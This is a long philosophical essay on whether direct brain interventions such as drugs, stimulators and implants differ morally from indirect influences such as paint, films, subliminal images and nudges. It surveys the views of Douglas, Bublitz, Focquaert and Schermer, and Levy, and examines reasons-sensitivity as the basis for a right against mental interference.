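The first option is to accept that Calming Spray's effect on the mind is not seriously objectionable and that most of the problem is that it enters the body. But Antiviral Spray enters the body in the same way, so Calming Spray would then be hardly any worse than Antiviral Spray, which seems wrong. It would also be odd if Calming Spray were worse than the paint because of its bodily effects, when its mental effects seem to matter more.

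A later example from Douglas and Forsberg makes this option look even less attractive. A student of neuroscience notices that her housemate has a sore leg. She creeps into the housemate's room and holds magnets just above the housemate's scalp, which dulls the pain for several days. Nothing touches the housemate, but Douglas and Forsberg think the student clearly acts wrongly. The example isn't a perfect test, because creeping into the room was already wrong, but using the magnets seems to be a further wrong that is hard to explain by the bodily intrusion alone.

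Few people will want to take the alternative view that painting the walls green is also seriously objectionable, or to extend that suspicion to a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level.

The remaining option is to insist that the spray is worse for the mind than the paint, although nobody can explain why. This fits people's reactions to the original cases but gives little help with new ones. If a superintendent filled the corridors with the scent of lavender and the prisoners became calmer, it might be because they enjoyed the smell, or because some chemical in lavender passed from their lungs into their blood. The lavender would resemble the green walls in the first case and the spray in the second. Anyone who draws the line at the senses would have to wait for a chemist's report before deciding how objectionable the lavender was, and someone who takes this last option couldn't say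 why the report should matter.

Douglas says that his comparison of one drug with one colour of paint supports no general conclusion about the two classes of influence. He thinks the argument extends some way, for instance to a spray and a paint colour in a university or a company, but allows that he may have missed a good explanation. *What is Criminal Rehabilitation?*, which he co-wrote, puts his view more strongly, reporting that he "rejects the moral significance of the distinction". His prison cases support a narrower claim, that bypassing perception is not always a worse way of affecting a mind than producing the same effect through perception.

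### Stimuli the senses evolved to process

Bublitz can accept that narrower claim. He bases the line on the generalisation that people have more control over what reaches them through their senses than over electricity, magnetic fields or chemical changes in their brains. He extends this to stimuli people don't notice. He suggests that evolution shaped the brain to process what comes through the senses, so the system as a whole has more control over an unnoticed image than over a drug.

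This is plausible for many ordinary influences. People stop noticing a steady hum and learn to discount what a flatterer tells them. In one optical illusion, two equal lines look different in length, but someone who has measured them doesn't believe they differ. These checks don't apply to a drug that has reached its target in the brain.

The appeal to evolution is weaker than it looks because evolution also gave the body defences against chemicals. The liver breaks down many drugs, the blood-brain barrier keeps others out, and regular coffee drinkers become less sensitive to caffeine. If unconscious visual processing counts as control over an image, it is unclear why the liver's processing of a drug shouldn't count as control over the drug.

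Bublitz could answer that the senses are connected to the rest of what a person knows and wants, whereas the liver is not. A shopper who learns that a store plays slow music to keep customers inside may decide to leave. Learning how a sedative works won't stop it from making her sleepy, although she can use that knowledge to decide not to drive. This would be a better argument than the appeal to evolution, but it helps least with the influences that cause most concern. A subliminal advertisement reaches the viewer through her eyes, but it is designed so that what she knows won't interfere. Ligthart reports a similar objection from the philosopher Jesper Ryberg, who says that people can sometimes control indirect influences but "quite often" cannot.

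Bublitz acknowledges that his claim rests on empirical assumptions and may have exceptions. He also admits that people lack full control even over influences they are aware of, since a heartbreaking story about refugees can move them even if they don't want it to. *Why Means Matter* offers a second difference: direct interventions "misappropriate mechanisms of the brain". Morphine, for example, acts on receptors that normally respond to the body's own painkillers. But using a mechanism for something other than its natural purpose isn't wrong in itself. If it were, contraceptive pills would be wrong too. *Why Means Matter* also describes naturalness as a dubious basis for the distinction.

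If Bublitz's generalisation about control is true, it could support a legal rule despite Douglas's example, just as an age limit can be sensible even though it excludes some mature seventeen-year-olds. Lawmakers might forbid all calming sprays because most drugs leave people little control, even if one imaginary spray leaves them as much control as a coat of paint does. But the generalisation doesn't make that spray a worse interference with the mind than the paint. As far as control is concerned, Bublitz would have to accept Douglas's first option for this pair.

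A legal rule could also use the distinction in more than one way. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno have proposed a human right to mental integrity that would protect people only from direct interventions. Ligthart objects that this would take away protection that people already have. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, has treated the publication of defamatory statements about a person, and of sexual photographs of them, as harmful to their psychological integrity, although publication affects the mind only indirectly. The objection applies less to Bublitz's proposal, because he only presumes that indirect influences are permissible. Ligthart prefers a right that covers significant interference of either kind, and would have courts consider directness when they decide whether the interference was justified. A government that had used electrodes might then need a stronger justification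 than one that had used posters, provided that people do have less control over the effects of electrodes.

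## Drawing the line at the person's own activity and control

A patient in cognitive behavioural therapy has to watch for gloomy thoughts, question them, and practise between sessions. A patient with a brain stimulator can benefit without such effort. In their 2015 paper, Focquaert and Schermer argue that the distinction between direct and indirect means matters morally only so far as it matches the difference between passive and active interventions.

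An active intervention works only if the person makes a psychological or behavioural effort that contributes to the change, while a passive one brings about the change by itself. Someone who has deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's tremor has to go through surgery, have the battery replaced and adjust to a new situation, but she does nothing herself to stop the tremor, so the intervention is passive.

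The direct/indirect and active/passive distinctions don't coincide, and Focquaert and Schermer never thought they did. Replying to the legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw, they classed subliminal messages as completely passive, although these come through the senses, and put hypnosis towards the passive end. They claim that direct interventions are more likely to be passive, and so more likely to be a problem.

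It is not obvious why effort should matter, since taking the lift is not objectionable just because climbing the stairs takes more effort. Focquaert and Schermer answer that passive interventions make it harder for people to withdraw consent partway through, and can change people abruptly or without their noticing.

### Stopping partway

Suppose a woman enters therapy to control her temper. After a few weeks she may be glad that she is staying out of trouble, or she may feel that she is losing her spontaneity. Because therapy works slowly and only with her help, she can welcome some changes, resist others, or stop going. A procedure that changed her all at once would not give her that chance. Someone could also impose it on her, since it wouldn't need her cooperation.

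Simon Gaus, a philosopher who commented on the paper, objects that people can use this power to stop an intervention only if they know it is happening. A child whose parents praise her for sharing takes an active part in her own moral education, but she can't decide to end it because she doesn't know that anyone is trying to improve her. Gaus thinks that most traditional moral education is like this. If an intervention is active only when people knowingly take part in it, then most moral education is passive. If they needn't know, then an intervention's being active doesn't give them the power to refuse it.

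Focquaert and Schermer reply that active participation does require awareness, but that effective moral education isn't passive, because people can't develop complex moral reasoning without paying attention. This argument is convincing for an ethics seminar, but less so for teaching a four-year-old to share.

Gaus also doubts that several small decisions are more autonomous than one large one. A patient who agrees to a whole treatment in advance knows that it hasn't influenced her decision, whereas a patient who decides in week ten whether to continue is deciding with a mind that nine weeks of treatment have already changed. Gaus assumes that both patients are equally well informed, but the patient in week ten usually knows much more about what the treatment is doing to her. He grants that early effects can be a guide to later ones when a treatment has a specific target, as therapy for anger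 does.

Speed doesn't separate direct from indirect means either. Shaw imagines a drug that slightly strengthens a person's empathy with each weekly injection, which would give him months to change his mind. She also imagines a reckless driver who hears a crash victim speak and never drives recklessly again. The driver changes suddenly and perhaps for good, but nobody would worry about his autonomy. Focquaert and Schermer accept that both kinds of case are possible, though they think a sudden moral change is unlikely in someone who has never thought about the matter.

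### Changes that the patient doesn't notice

The second worry is about narrative identity, roughly a person's understanding of who she is and how she came to be that way. Marya Schechtman, whose work Focquaert and Schermer draw on, describes a depressed person who cheers up so fast with deep brain stimulation that one life story seems to break off and another to begin. Focquaert and Schermer don't think this makes the treatment wrong. If doctors prepare patients for such a change and counsel them afterwards, patients can often make it part of their story.

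They are more troubled by changes that patients overlook or deny. They cite a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became euphoric after surgeons implanted a stimulator. He began a relationship with a married woman, spent his savings on clothes and parties, took out several mortgages to buy houses, and crashed his new cars. While the stimulator was on, he denied that his personality had changed. When his doctors turned it off, he admitted that his judgement had been impaired, but his difficulties with movement came back.

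Justin Caouette, another commentator, asks why it should matter if people don't know where a change came from. He imagines Manuel, a callous man whose mother makes him more empathetic by a direct intervention while he sleeps. Manuel notices that he cares more about people but doesn't know why. People who mellow often can't explain the change either. Focquaert and Schermer reply that a person's approval of a change doesn't make it his own if manipulation produced the approval. Otherwise brainwashing would be unobjectionable whenever it made people approve of how it had changed them.

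The reply is good, but it doesn't depend on how much effort the person makes. A cult can demand hours of chanting and study from its recruits, but their hard work doesn't make their new approval of the cult any more their own.

### The film, the drug and the off switch

Bublitz largely agrees with Focquaert and Schermer's conclusions, but he doubts that they should focus on activity. He imagines a government arranging nationwide screenings of a film about Yazidis who escape enslavement by the Islamic State and cross to Europe in a dangerous boat. The film changes many viewers' opinions about immigration and moves some to help refugees. The influence is indirect, but the viewers have made hardly any mental effort. He compares them with people who take LSD and become more at peace with themselves and others. During the experience they may watch for changes in their own minds, explore their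 altered perceptions and puzzle over questions that now look different. This takes effort, and the effort seems to affect what the drug does to them.

Focquaert and Schermer could say that the film leaves its viewers room to reflect. Bublitz answers that a pill does too, at least once it wears off. He adds that having room to reflect is not the same as making an effort. Passive interventions are also not always harder to stop, since the brain stimulator can be switched off.

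Bublitz proposes that what matters is control. People usually control whatever needs their conscious effort, which is why activity looked important, but they can also have control without effort. A patient who adjusts her own stimulator decides what it does, even though its effects then follow automatically. The device might even let her control moods she could never have changed by trying. In his view, the problem arises when other people control such a device without her consent.

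Focquaert and Schermer agree that control matters and say they will consider treating active participation as one aspect of it. They understand control very broadly, including entering treatment voluntarily and endorsing its results both before and after. They still maintain that direct interventions are more likely to interfere with people's reflection, and that drugs usually leave more room for reflection than deep brain stimulation does.

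An off switch gives a person control only if they can still judge whether to use it, so it is less reassuring than Bublitz suggests. The doctors of the man with Parkinson's disease could stop the stimulation at any time, but while it was on he saw nothing wrong, so he had no reason to ask them to.

Operating the device oneself isn't enough either. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes an experiment that Robert Heath's group at Tulane University published in 1963. The researchers implanted electrodes in eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button for stimulating himself. They classified each electrode as rewarding or aversive and, during the experiment, varied which ones the lever and button activated. The man was active in that he pressed the button, but the researchers decided what pressing it would do to him. The paper treats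 the experiment as a clear example of mind control, and Bublitz's criterion gives the same result.

### The complete works of Ayn Rand

Bublitz and Merkel argue that direct interventions bypass people's psychological capacities, leaving them with mental states that they control less and that reflect less of who they are. Levy tried to answer this argument in a 2016 seminar at Oxford. According to the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, he asked his audience to consider two ways of making a man more individualistic. The first is to make him read the complete works of Ayn Rand, the novelist and champion of self-interest. The second is to wait until he falls asleep and perform a small operation on the areas of his brain responsible for individualism. Levy claimed that the man has the same level of control in both cases.

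This is surprising, but it has some merit. Readers don't decide to let a novel influence them, and someone who spends a thousand pages admiring Rand's heroes may absorb their outlook without examining it. Levy also pointed out that works of art can change people's feelings and morals without anyone intending it, and that marketing and nudges seem to exert more outside control over people than the enhancements now available.

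The blog's author answers that the reader can stop to think halfway through the books and decide that individualism is wrong, which nobody can do during an operation in his sleep. A commenter replies that this changes the example. If the reader might reject individualism, the books and the operation no longer have the same effect, and the parity principle applies only when everything else is equal.

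This rejoinder protects the principle by making it hard to use. Almost any book can fail to persuade its reader, so hardly any real book would be comparable with an operation that was sure to work. The results can also be equal while the reader keeps his opportunity to object. Suppose he could have rejected Rand's ideas at any point, but finished every page and ended up exactly as individualistic as the operation would have made him. He still had a chance to prevent the change, which the sleeping man never had. Similarly, someone who spends the night in an unlocked room is better off in one respect than someone whose host has locked him in, even if neither tries the door.

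Levy could count this opportunity as one of an intervention's effects on a person. But "effects" would then include how the change came about as well as its results, so step 4, the claim that the choice of means matters only through its effects, would no longer conflict with what most critics believe.

Levy's example does refute the view that reading always gives people control. In it, a lonely fifteen-year-old reads Rand and adopts her outlook without noticing. He could in principle stop and object, but it never occurs to him that there is anything to object to.

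### Whether people can tell

The power to object does little for people who can't tell that something is changing them. Brain surgery provides some evidence on whether people can tell, because surgeons often keep patients awake and stimulate parts of the brain to find out which ones to spare.

Between 1928 and 1947, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleagues electrically stimulated the brains of more than 400 patients, most famously making them move. One patient whose hand had moved told him, "I didn't do that, you did that", according to *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, the Association for Psychological Science's report of a talk by the psychologist Daniel Wegner. Patients commonly said that Penfield had "pulled" the movement out of them, even when it looked complex and voluntary. In *Mind's Best Trick*, Wegner argues that these reports make sense only if the experience of willing an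 action is an addition to the action and not its cause. A simpler explanation is that the patients could tell they hadn't decided to move.

In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), José Delgado describes a patient who apparently couldn't tell movements caused by brain stimulation from his own. When Delgado's team stimulated part of the internal capsule, a band of nerve fibres deep in the brain, the patient turned his head and slowly moved his body as if searching for something. They did this six times over two days, and each time the patient treated the movement as his own and had a sensible explanation, such as "I am looking for my slippers" or "I heard a noise".

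Delgado couldn't tell whether the patient was inventing a reason for a movement the electrode had caused, as many people would assume, or whether the current had caused a hallucination that led him to look around. If the patient did seem to hear a noise, "I heard a noise" was an honest and fairly accurate answer. Also, this was only one patient, described in what *Neurorights in History* calls a popular science book. Another of Delgado's patients knew that his hand was closing against his will. When Delgado's team asked him to keep his fingers straight, he couldn't, and he remarked that the doctor's electricity must be stronger than his will.

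A later experiment separated the intention to move from the movement. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. The results depended on where they applied the current:

| Where they applied the current | What the patients reported | What their bodies did |
|---|---|---|
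| Right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain | A strong intention and desire to move the left hand, arm or foot | No movement |
| Left inferior parietal cortex | An intention to move the lips and talk | No movement |
| The parietal areas, with a stronger current | A belief that they had moved | No muscle activity that the researchers could detect |
| Premotor cortex, nearer the front | A firm denial that they had moved | The mouth or limbs moved |

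So these patients made mistakes in both directions. The parietal result should be treated with some caution because it comes from only some of the seven patients. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that one of them had a tumour near the stimulated spot, which might have caused the surrounding cortex to reorganise. It also found that magnetic pulses over a nearby parietal area gave people no sensation of movement, though the pulses were much briefer than Desmurget's currents and mostly aimed at a different spot.

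*Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, a 2020 study, supports the premotor result with the opposite case, in which stimulation stops a movement. Patients performed a task with the right hand and said whether they were doing it correctly. Stimulating the premotor cortex stopped the hand completely, yet in eight of nine trials the patients reported that they were still doing the task. When the researchers stopped the hand by stimulating an area that processes touch, patients noticed every time. The study tested four patients at each site. Four more patients, who gave their reports afterwards, made the same mistake after premotor stimulation.

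Whether people recognise that a movement was imposed therefore depends on which part of the brain the current reaches. Even a wish to move produced by stimulation can feel either foreign or like the person's own. *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* contrasts the feeling of "wanting to move" produced by parietal stimulation with the uncontrollable "urge" produced by stimulating the supplementary motor cortex, an area further forward.

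None of these experiments gave anyone a new belief or value, and a brief desire to move a hand is very different from a political outlook. But the experiments show that a person's feeling of control is a poor test of whether she has any. If an electrode can produce an intention that seems to be the patient's own, it might also produce a wish to continue the treatment. Focquaert and Schermer's safeguards partly allow for this, since doctors would tell patients about changes that other people have noticed.

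### Control as a line

Control clearly matters. It helps explain what was wrong with Heath's experiment and what would be wrong with operating on Levy's sleeping man. But a few of the cases show that it doesn't separate persuasion from direct intervention.

| Influence | Route | Can she refuse it beforehand? | Can she stop it partway? | Can she undo it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | Indirect | Yes | Yes | No |
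| The film about refugees | Indirect | Yes | Yes, by leaving | No |
| A secret subliminal message | Indirect | No | No | No |
| A stimulator that she adjusts herself | Direct | Yes | Yes | Mostly, by switching it off |
| Secret surgery in her sleep | Direct | No | No | No |

The stimulator scores best in this table, provided that it leaves her judgement intact, and the subliminal message scores as badly as the surgery. A defender of the argument from physical mediation can therefore agree that control matters and still deny that direct and indirect means differ in kind. Even if Bublitz is right that people usually have more control over what reaches them through their senses, that shows only a difference in how often each kind of influence leaves them in control.

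Control also comes in degrees, and in more than one form. Therapy is easy to stop but impossible to undo, whereas someone could agree to an injection that she couldn't interrupt but that would wear off by evening. To say which gives her more control, we would have to decide how much each form matters, and that might depend on what she wants. Shaw mentions Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. He gave up the power to change his mind in order to get what he had wanted when he was thinking clearly. Focquaert and Schermer reply that the case involves two kinds of autonomy, the right to make one's own choices and the ability to live by one's own values. Holding Ulysses to his earlier decision helps him live by his values but restricts his right to choose, though they think his earlier consent can justify this.

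Shaw's hardest example for a view that relies on control is an ordinary moral argument. A woman believes that something she plans to do is profitable and right, until a friend convinces her that it is wrong. She would much rather not believe this, but she can't stop believing it just because it is inconvenient. She has less power to refuse or reverse the change than a patient with an off switch, yet her friend hasn't undermined her autonomy at all. Shaw's explanation is that she could still have resisted the conclusion if her own moral reasoning had led her to find the grounds unpersuasive.

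## Drawing the line at sensitivity to reasons

Although the woman in Shaw's example couldn't refuse her friend's conclusion, the friend couldn't have made her accept just any conclusion. The friend succeeded because there were good reasons to think the plan was wrong, and the woman could tell they were good. She changed her mind through a reasons-sensitive process, meaning one that would have had a different result if the relevant reasons had been different.

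The reasons bearing on a mental change are the considerations that count for or against it. A forecast and a dark sky both bear on the belief that it will rain. An offer of £100 to anyone who believes it will rain doesn't bear on that belief, because the offer isn't evidence about the weather, though it might make someone wish she believed it. There can also be reasons for or against emotions and desires. Danger is a reason for fear, and a full stomach is a reason not to want another slice of cake.

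People often respond to reasons without deliberating. A chess master may see at a glance that a move loses, and would have judged it differently if the pieces had been placed differently. Conscious deliberation can also be insensitive to reasons. A man who badly wants a sports car might spend a week comparing it with a hatchback and then buy the sports car whatever the comparison shows.

An influence can be sensitive to reasons and still be unacceptable. A robber's gun gives his victim a strong reason to hand over her purse, and she would keep the purse if she saw that the gun was a toy. Someone who draws the line at sensitivity to reasons can say that the robber commits a different wrong, coercion, and claim only that influences that are not sensitive to reasons have a separate problem.

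### Whether moral enhancement bypasses reasoning

The philosopher John Harris has long criticised proposals to make people morally better with drugs. Harris (2010) argued in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that the only reliable methods for the foreseeable future are socialisation, education, parental supervision and ways of improving people's thinking in general. In a later book he complained that drugs meant to strengthen attitudes such as sympathy are "designed to bypass reasoning and act directly on attitudes".

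Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who advocate research into such drugs, quote this complaint and call it a misconception. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they define enhancing sympathy as making people able to feel more of it in response to reasons for it. Sympathy is always for something, such as another person's suffering, so a drug that clouded someone's awareness of suffering couldn't enhance their sympathy. They have in mind people who already judge that they ought to help the global poor but don't feel strongly enough to do it. They also grant that people would still need good judgement, because sympathy favours nearby suffering over distant suffering.

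This is a good answer to the fear that the drug would produce waves of sympathy for no reason. It doesn't fully answer Harris, because the drug first changes a person's capacity for sympathy and only later affects what he feels. Suppose someone slips it into Tom's tea on Monday, and on Tuesday he reads about a flood and gives money to the victims. His feelings on Tuesday are sensitive to reasons, since he wouldn't have had them if there had been no flood. But the drug would have strengthened his capacity for sympathy on Monday even if he had already been too sympathetic for his own good. Persson and Savulescu's answer applies to Tom's feelings on Tuesday, but Harris's complaint still applies to the change the drug made on Monday.

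### Douglas's argument from cases

In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas makes this kind of insensitivity central to a moral right. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), the right protects people against actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons that bear on the alteration. Douglas means it to be the mental counterpart of the right against bodily interference. He gives two arguments for it, one from cases and one from self-ownership.

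*An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (Douglas, 2024) argues in detail from cases. It starts with Lucien, the gloomy man whose housemate stimulates his brain while he sleeps. The current lifts his mood for a week and has no other effects, except those that follow from his being less gloomy. Douglas thinks the housemate wrongs Lucien and asks how.

Lucien's lack of consent can't be the whole explanation, because people compliment strangers or point out a beautiful sunset without asking permission to change anyone's mood. Some further right must explain why the housemate needed consent when these people did not. Douglas looks for that right by altering the case to remove the likely explanations one at a time.

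| Version | What Douglas changes | The explanation he is testing |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | A brain tumour already fixes how gloomy Lucien is. | The housemate reduced Lucien's control over his mood. |
| Spiked Coffee | A barista has been causing the gloom with a drug. | The housemate made Lucien's mood depend more on interference by others. |
| Dream Modulation | The barista's drug causes gloom only in wordless dreams of drifting clouds, which Lucien never remembers. | The housemate interfered with Lucien's rational or autonomous thought. |
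| Mentally Inert Neuromodulation | The current changes Lucien's brain about as much but has no effect on his mind. | The housemate interfered only with Lucien's body. |

Douglas thinks the housemate still wrongs Lucien in each of the first three versions, at least mildly in the case of the dreams. The wrong in the last version seems to him less serious, or at least different, although the effect on the brain is similar in size. He concludes that changing the dreams was a wrong against Lucien's mind as well as his body.

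The argument depends heavily on the final pair of cases. Someone who thinks a slightly nicer dream, instantly forgotten, makes no moral difference will see only a bodily wrong in both. The earlier versions can't change her mind, because control, independence or rational thought might explain what is wrong in them. But many people would probably be more disturbed to learn that a housemate had been adjusting their dreams than to learn that he had been passing an equally harmless current through their heads with no effect.

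The article also considers an objection close to the argument from physical mediation, that if the only way to alter a mind is to alter a body, a right over the body might already protect the mind. Douglas replies that two rights can apply to the same physical thing and forbid different treatment of it. For example, the owner of a copy of a novel can object if someone burns the copy, and the novelist can object if someone plagiarises the text. Similarly, a change to someone's neurons might be too slight to infringe her right over her body but still cause a large change in her mind.

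### The argument from self-ownership

Douglas also argues that people own themselves and therefore their minds, and that owners have a right against interference with what they own. Self-ownership would explain why people have the right at all. The cases can't explain this, and the 2024 article explicitly leaves it open.

Many philosophers reject self-ownership, though, partly because libertarians such as Nozick have used it to argue against taxation. Owning something also doesn't give a person a claim against everything that affects it. A homeowner can object if her neighbour repaints her front door, but not if he plants a garden so lovely that she grows dissatisfied with her own. Even someone who accepts that we own our minds therefore needs to know which ways of changing a mind violate that ownership.

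### What the right covers

Douglas's answer to that question is insensitivity to reasons, but the right has other limits. People can waive it, so a psychiatrist doesn't infringe it by prescribing an antidepressant to a patient who wants one. Other considerations can outweigh it, because Douglas takes a right to mean only that others have a duty to the person that counts against treating her in that way.

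The change must also be significant. In a blog post, *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), Douglas says that the size of an interference may depend on how important the altered mental state is. A state can be important because much else depends on it, as with a belief that the scientific method is a reliable guide to the truth. It can also matter because the person cares about it, as she might care about her attachment to a friend who died long ago, even if it hardly affects the rest of her mental life. Douglas is unsure whether later effects add to the size of the interference, such as a passion for model trains that someone develops partly because a drug in his coffee made him less gloomy.

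The right covers some influences that work through the senses. In 2024, Douglas relied on a narrower condition that he thought nobody would dispute. Under this condition, a person interferes with someone's mind if she alters it by purely physical means, without any mental process. He then described a case that the condition misses. While Lucien sleeps, the housemate plays a buzzing sound like that of a lamp that was on when Lucien received some good news. Lucien associates the sound with his happiness that day, and his dream becomes less gloomy. The sound works through his hearing and a mental association, but it still seems like interference to Douglas. Insensitivity to reasons explains why, since the buzzing would have cheered Lucien up whether or not he had anything to be cheerful about.

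Subliminal images can infringe the right for the same reason. Suppose a cinema flashes the name of a drink too briefly for anyone to notice, and some of the audience come to prefer that drink. The trick might work only on thirsty people, and so be sensitive to their reasons for wanting something to drink. But they would have come to prefer that drink even if it had tasted awful, so the process is insensitive to the reasons for or against preferring it.

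Loot boxes are a less clear example. Douglas counts them as a form of conditioning, in which rewards strengthen a habit. Because the prizes are random and the next one might be good, a player can develop an urge to keep buying. At first her urge is a response to a reason, as a games company could point out, since she has learned that some boxes contain things she wants. The test is whether the urge weakens when the reasons do. If she reads the odds, works out that the next box isn't worth the price and still wants it just as much, the conditioning has become insensitive to the reasons against buying. A process can be more or less sensitive to reasons, so one game might infringe the right while another with better odds and a spending limit does not.

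### The spray and the walls again

Douglas's older puzzle was why it seems worse to calm prisoners with a harmless spray than with green paint. Drawing the line at sensitivity to reasons doesn't solve it, because the spray and the paint fall on the same side of that line: each would calm even a prisoner who had good reason to be angry.

Douglas could say that the paint infringes the prisoners' right but that preventing violence justifies it. But the spray prevents just as much violence, so the same justification would cover the spray. He could also say that the paint's effect is too small to count, but he stipulated that the two effects are equal. He writes in his summary of the book that the right protects people against "some" actions that work through processes insensitive to reasons, so he could exempt the paint, but he would need grounds for doing so. Without them, his theory fits best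 with objecting to the paint as well, which few people wanted to do.

### Four combinations

Since an influence can be direct or indirect, and sensitive or insensitive to reasons, there are four combinations.

| | Sensitive to reasons | Insensitive to reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Indirect** | A friend explains why a plan is wrong. | A cinema flashes a subliminal image. |
| **Direct** | An implant plays accurate announcements inside a traveller's head, and she decides whether to believe them. | Someone puts a mood-lifting drug in a colleague's coffee. |

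Most familiar examples fall into the top left and bottom right cells, which is probably why people easily treat "direct" and "insensitive to reasons" as the same thing. The bottom left cell is the hardest to find examples for, and the implant needs a fuller description.

Suppose Ana has an implant connected to the railway's computer. When her train is cancelled, the implant stimulates her auditory cortex so that she seems to hear an announcement. She believes the announcements because they have been right before, and she would stop believing them after two or three false ones. The stimulation is a direct intervention, but she evaluates what she hears as she would a voice from a loudspeaker.

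The electrode that gave Ana the belief itself whenever the computer listed her train as cancelled also seems to meet the definition of reasons-sensitivity. But it responds to only one of the reasons relevant to the belief. If the computer made a mistake and Ana watched her train pull in, the electrode would keep making her believe it was cancelled. A process should count as reasons-sensitive only if it responds to a reasonable range of the relevant reasons, including reasons to distrust the source.

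It also matters who responds to the reasons. Suppose a surgeon studies the evidence on some question for years and then implants the best-supported answer in her patients. She would have implanted a different answer if the evidence had been different, so her patients' beliefs depend on the evidence. But the surgeon has done all the reasoning. Douglas (2024) asks whether someone must explicitly recognise a reason or whether it is enough that her response somehow tracks it. Explicit recognition is too much to require, given how the chess master sees his move. But the surgeon's patients show that tracking can be enough only if it is done by the person whose mind changes.

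If someone had put the announcement implant in Ana's head without her consent, she could object to the surgery, among other things. She could also object that the implant makes her hear things by purely physical means, which is enough for interference on Douglas's 2024 condition. But she couldn't say that it had implanted the belief that her train was cancelled, because it left her to draw that conclusion herself from what she heard.

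### Drugs that restore the ability to reason

A drug that helps someone think belongs in a different category from the implant. Suppose an infection has made a man delirious, and he is convinced that the nurses are poisoning him. A drug clears the delirium. He then notices that the nurses are treating everyone else the same way, and gives up the belief.

Unlike Ana's implant, the drug gives the man no evidence. It would have cleared his delirium even if the nurses had been poisoners, so its effect is not sensitive to whether they were. His later change of mind is sensitive to this, because if he had woken to see a nurse pouring something from an unmarked bottle into his drip, he might have kept his suspicion, with better grounds for it.

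Doctors therefore need a justification for giving him the drug, though not for what he concludes afterwards. Advance consent could provide one. Douglas imagines a person who agrees, while competent, that a doctor may restrain him and inject a calming drug if he ever becomes delirious. Douglas thinks the doctor would then probably not infringe any right. In an emergency, the danger to the man's life might be enough to justify giving the drug.

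An antidepressant may sometimes work in a similar way. The patient who stopped believing she was worthless after sixteen weeks on a drug may have revised the belief herself, because her mood lifted and she could look fairly at evidence she had been dismissing. Or the belief may have faded along with the low mood, and would have faded just as much if she had had something to be ashamed of. She couldn't tell from her relief alone which had happened.

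### Whether nudges give reasons

Many nudges seem to belong with the subliminal image. More new staff save for retirement if their employer enrols them in a pension scheme unless they opt out, but critics say that such policies bypass people's reasoning. Levy rejects this criticism in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). He argues that a well-designed nudge gives people a reason, and that the mental mechanism it acts on exists to respond to such reasons. A new employee who leaves the default alone might be treating it as advice, assuming that the firm chose something suitable for people like her. She may do this without ever putting it into words, just as people follow a crowd towards a station exit without putting their reason into words.

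If Levy is right, many nudges belong in the top left cell of the table, beside the friend's explanation. This is compatible with drawing the line at reasons, but the line would permit more nudges than their critics expect.

However, his argument relies on what a mental mechanism is for, whereas reasons-sensitivity is defined by what the result depends on. A mechanism for responding to reasons can operate even when its result doesn't depend on them. Hunger, for example, is for responding to the body's need for food. A restaurant that secretly spikes its drinks to increase appetite uses that mechanism but doesn't give its customers a reason to eat, because they would feel hungry even if they had just had lunch. Similarly, people may favour the first name on a ballot because things at the top of a list are often there for a good reason. When officials draw the order by lot, the mechanism still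 operates, but the voter's choice no longer depends on anything relevant to it.

The pension default is harder to classify. An employee who accepts a carefully chosen default is relying on a sensible adviser, but she may accept a default just as readily when her employer chose it for the commission. People can also mistake a liar for an honest adviser, though, and she can find out about the commission and switch. Her response is sensitive to reasons to the extent that such discoveries would change it, so a default that people can notice and question more plausibly gives them reasons than an arrangement that works only while nobody thinks about it.

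Levy's earlier paper *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes nudges that resemble the drug for delirium. It calls them "nudges to reason" because they change minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. For example, people sometimes cling to a belief more firmly after seeing evidence against it, so someone who wants to correct them might present the evidence through a news channel they are less inclined to resist. The choice of channel adds nothing to the evidence. Levy acknowledges that critics may still object to how such a nudge works, even if they grant that it leaves people better at judging the evidence. Critics could say the same of a drug, although choosing a news channel doesn't require anyone's consent.

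### Whether the right forbids too much

People influence one another constantly, so a right against mental interference could make everyone a wrongdoer. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024) object in *Neurorights in question* that some definitions of the right are so broad that they make violations ubiquitous and trivialise the harms the right is meant to prevent.

The definitions vary. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, collect several, including Shaw's proposal that someone can infringe the right by "intentionally interfering with a person's mental states through non-rational means". They also show that if a notebook or phone can be part of its owner's mind, the right would cover much more than her brain, and brain technology would no longer be a uniquely serious threat to it. Douglas is willing to accept that tearing a page from someone's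 diary could infringe the right. For those who find this absurd, he suggests limiting the right to the parts of the mind that aren't in external objects.

The objection is strongest against views like the one in *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (Ratoff 2024), which holds that people have a right to form their attitudes in light of reasons. On this view, the only fully permissible ways to influence someone's thinking are those that seek to engage her rational faculties, so a host who dims the lights to relax her guests does something less than fully permissible.

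Drawing the line at reasons exempts much everyday influence. Someone who changes her mind because she is told that rain is forecast, or is shown dark clouds, is responding to evidence. Scent, music and tone of voice are harder cases. Douglas's own example is a person who wears perfume on a date and so makes the other person feel attracted. Wearing perfume doesn't seem wrong, though it gives the other person no reason for the feeling, and the feeling isn't always trivial, since some dates lead to marriage. Douglas could plausibly say that people who go on dates accept this sort of influence, but people don't accept the music in a supermarket in the same way.

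Zohny and colleagues defend a narrower view, on which a technology threatens mental integrity only if it bypasses people's reasoning in ways that reliably alienate them from their own mental states. Perfume clearly wouldn't count as a threat. But it seems that a technology that changed people's convictions and reliably left them delighted with the result wouldn't count either, which is a serious problem for the view.

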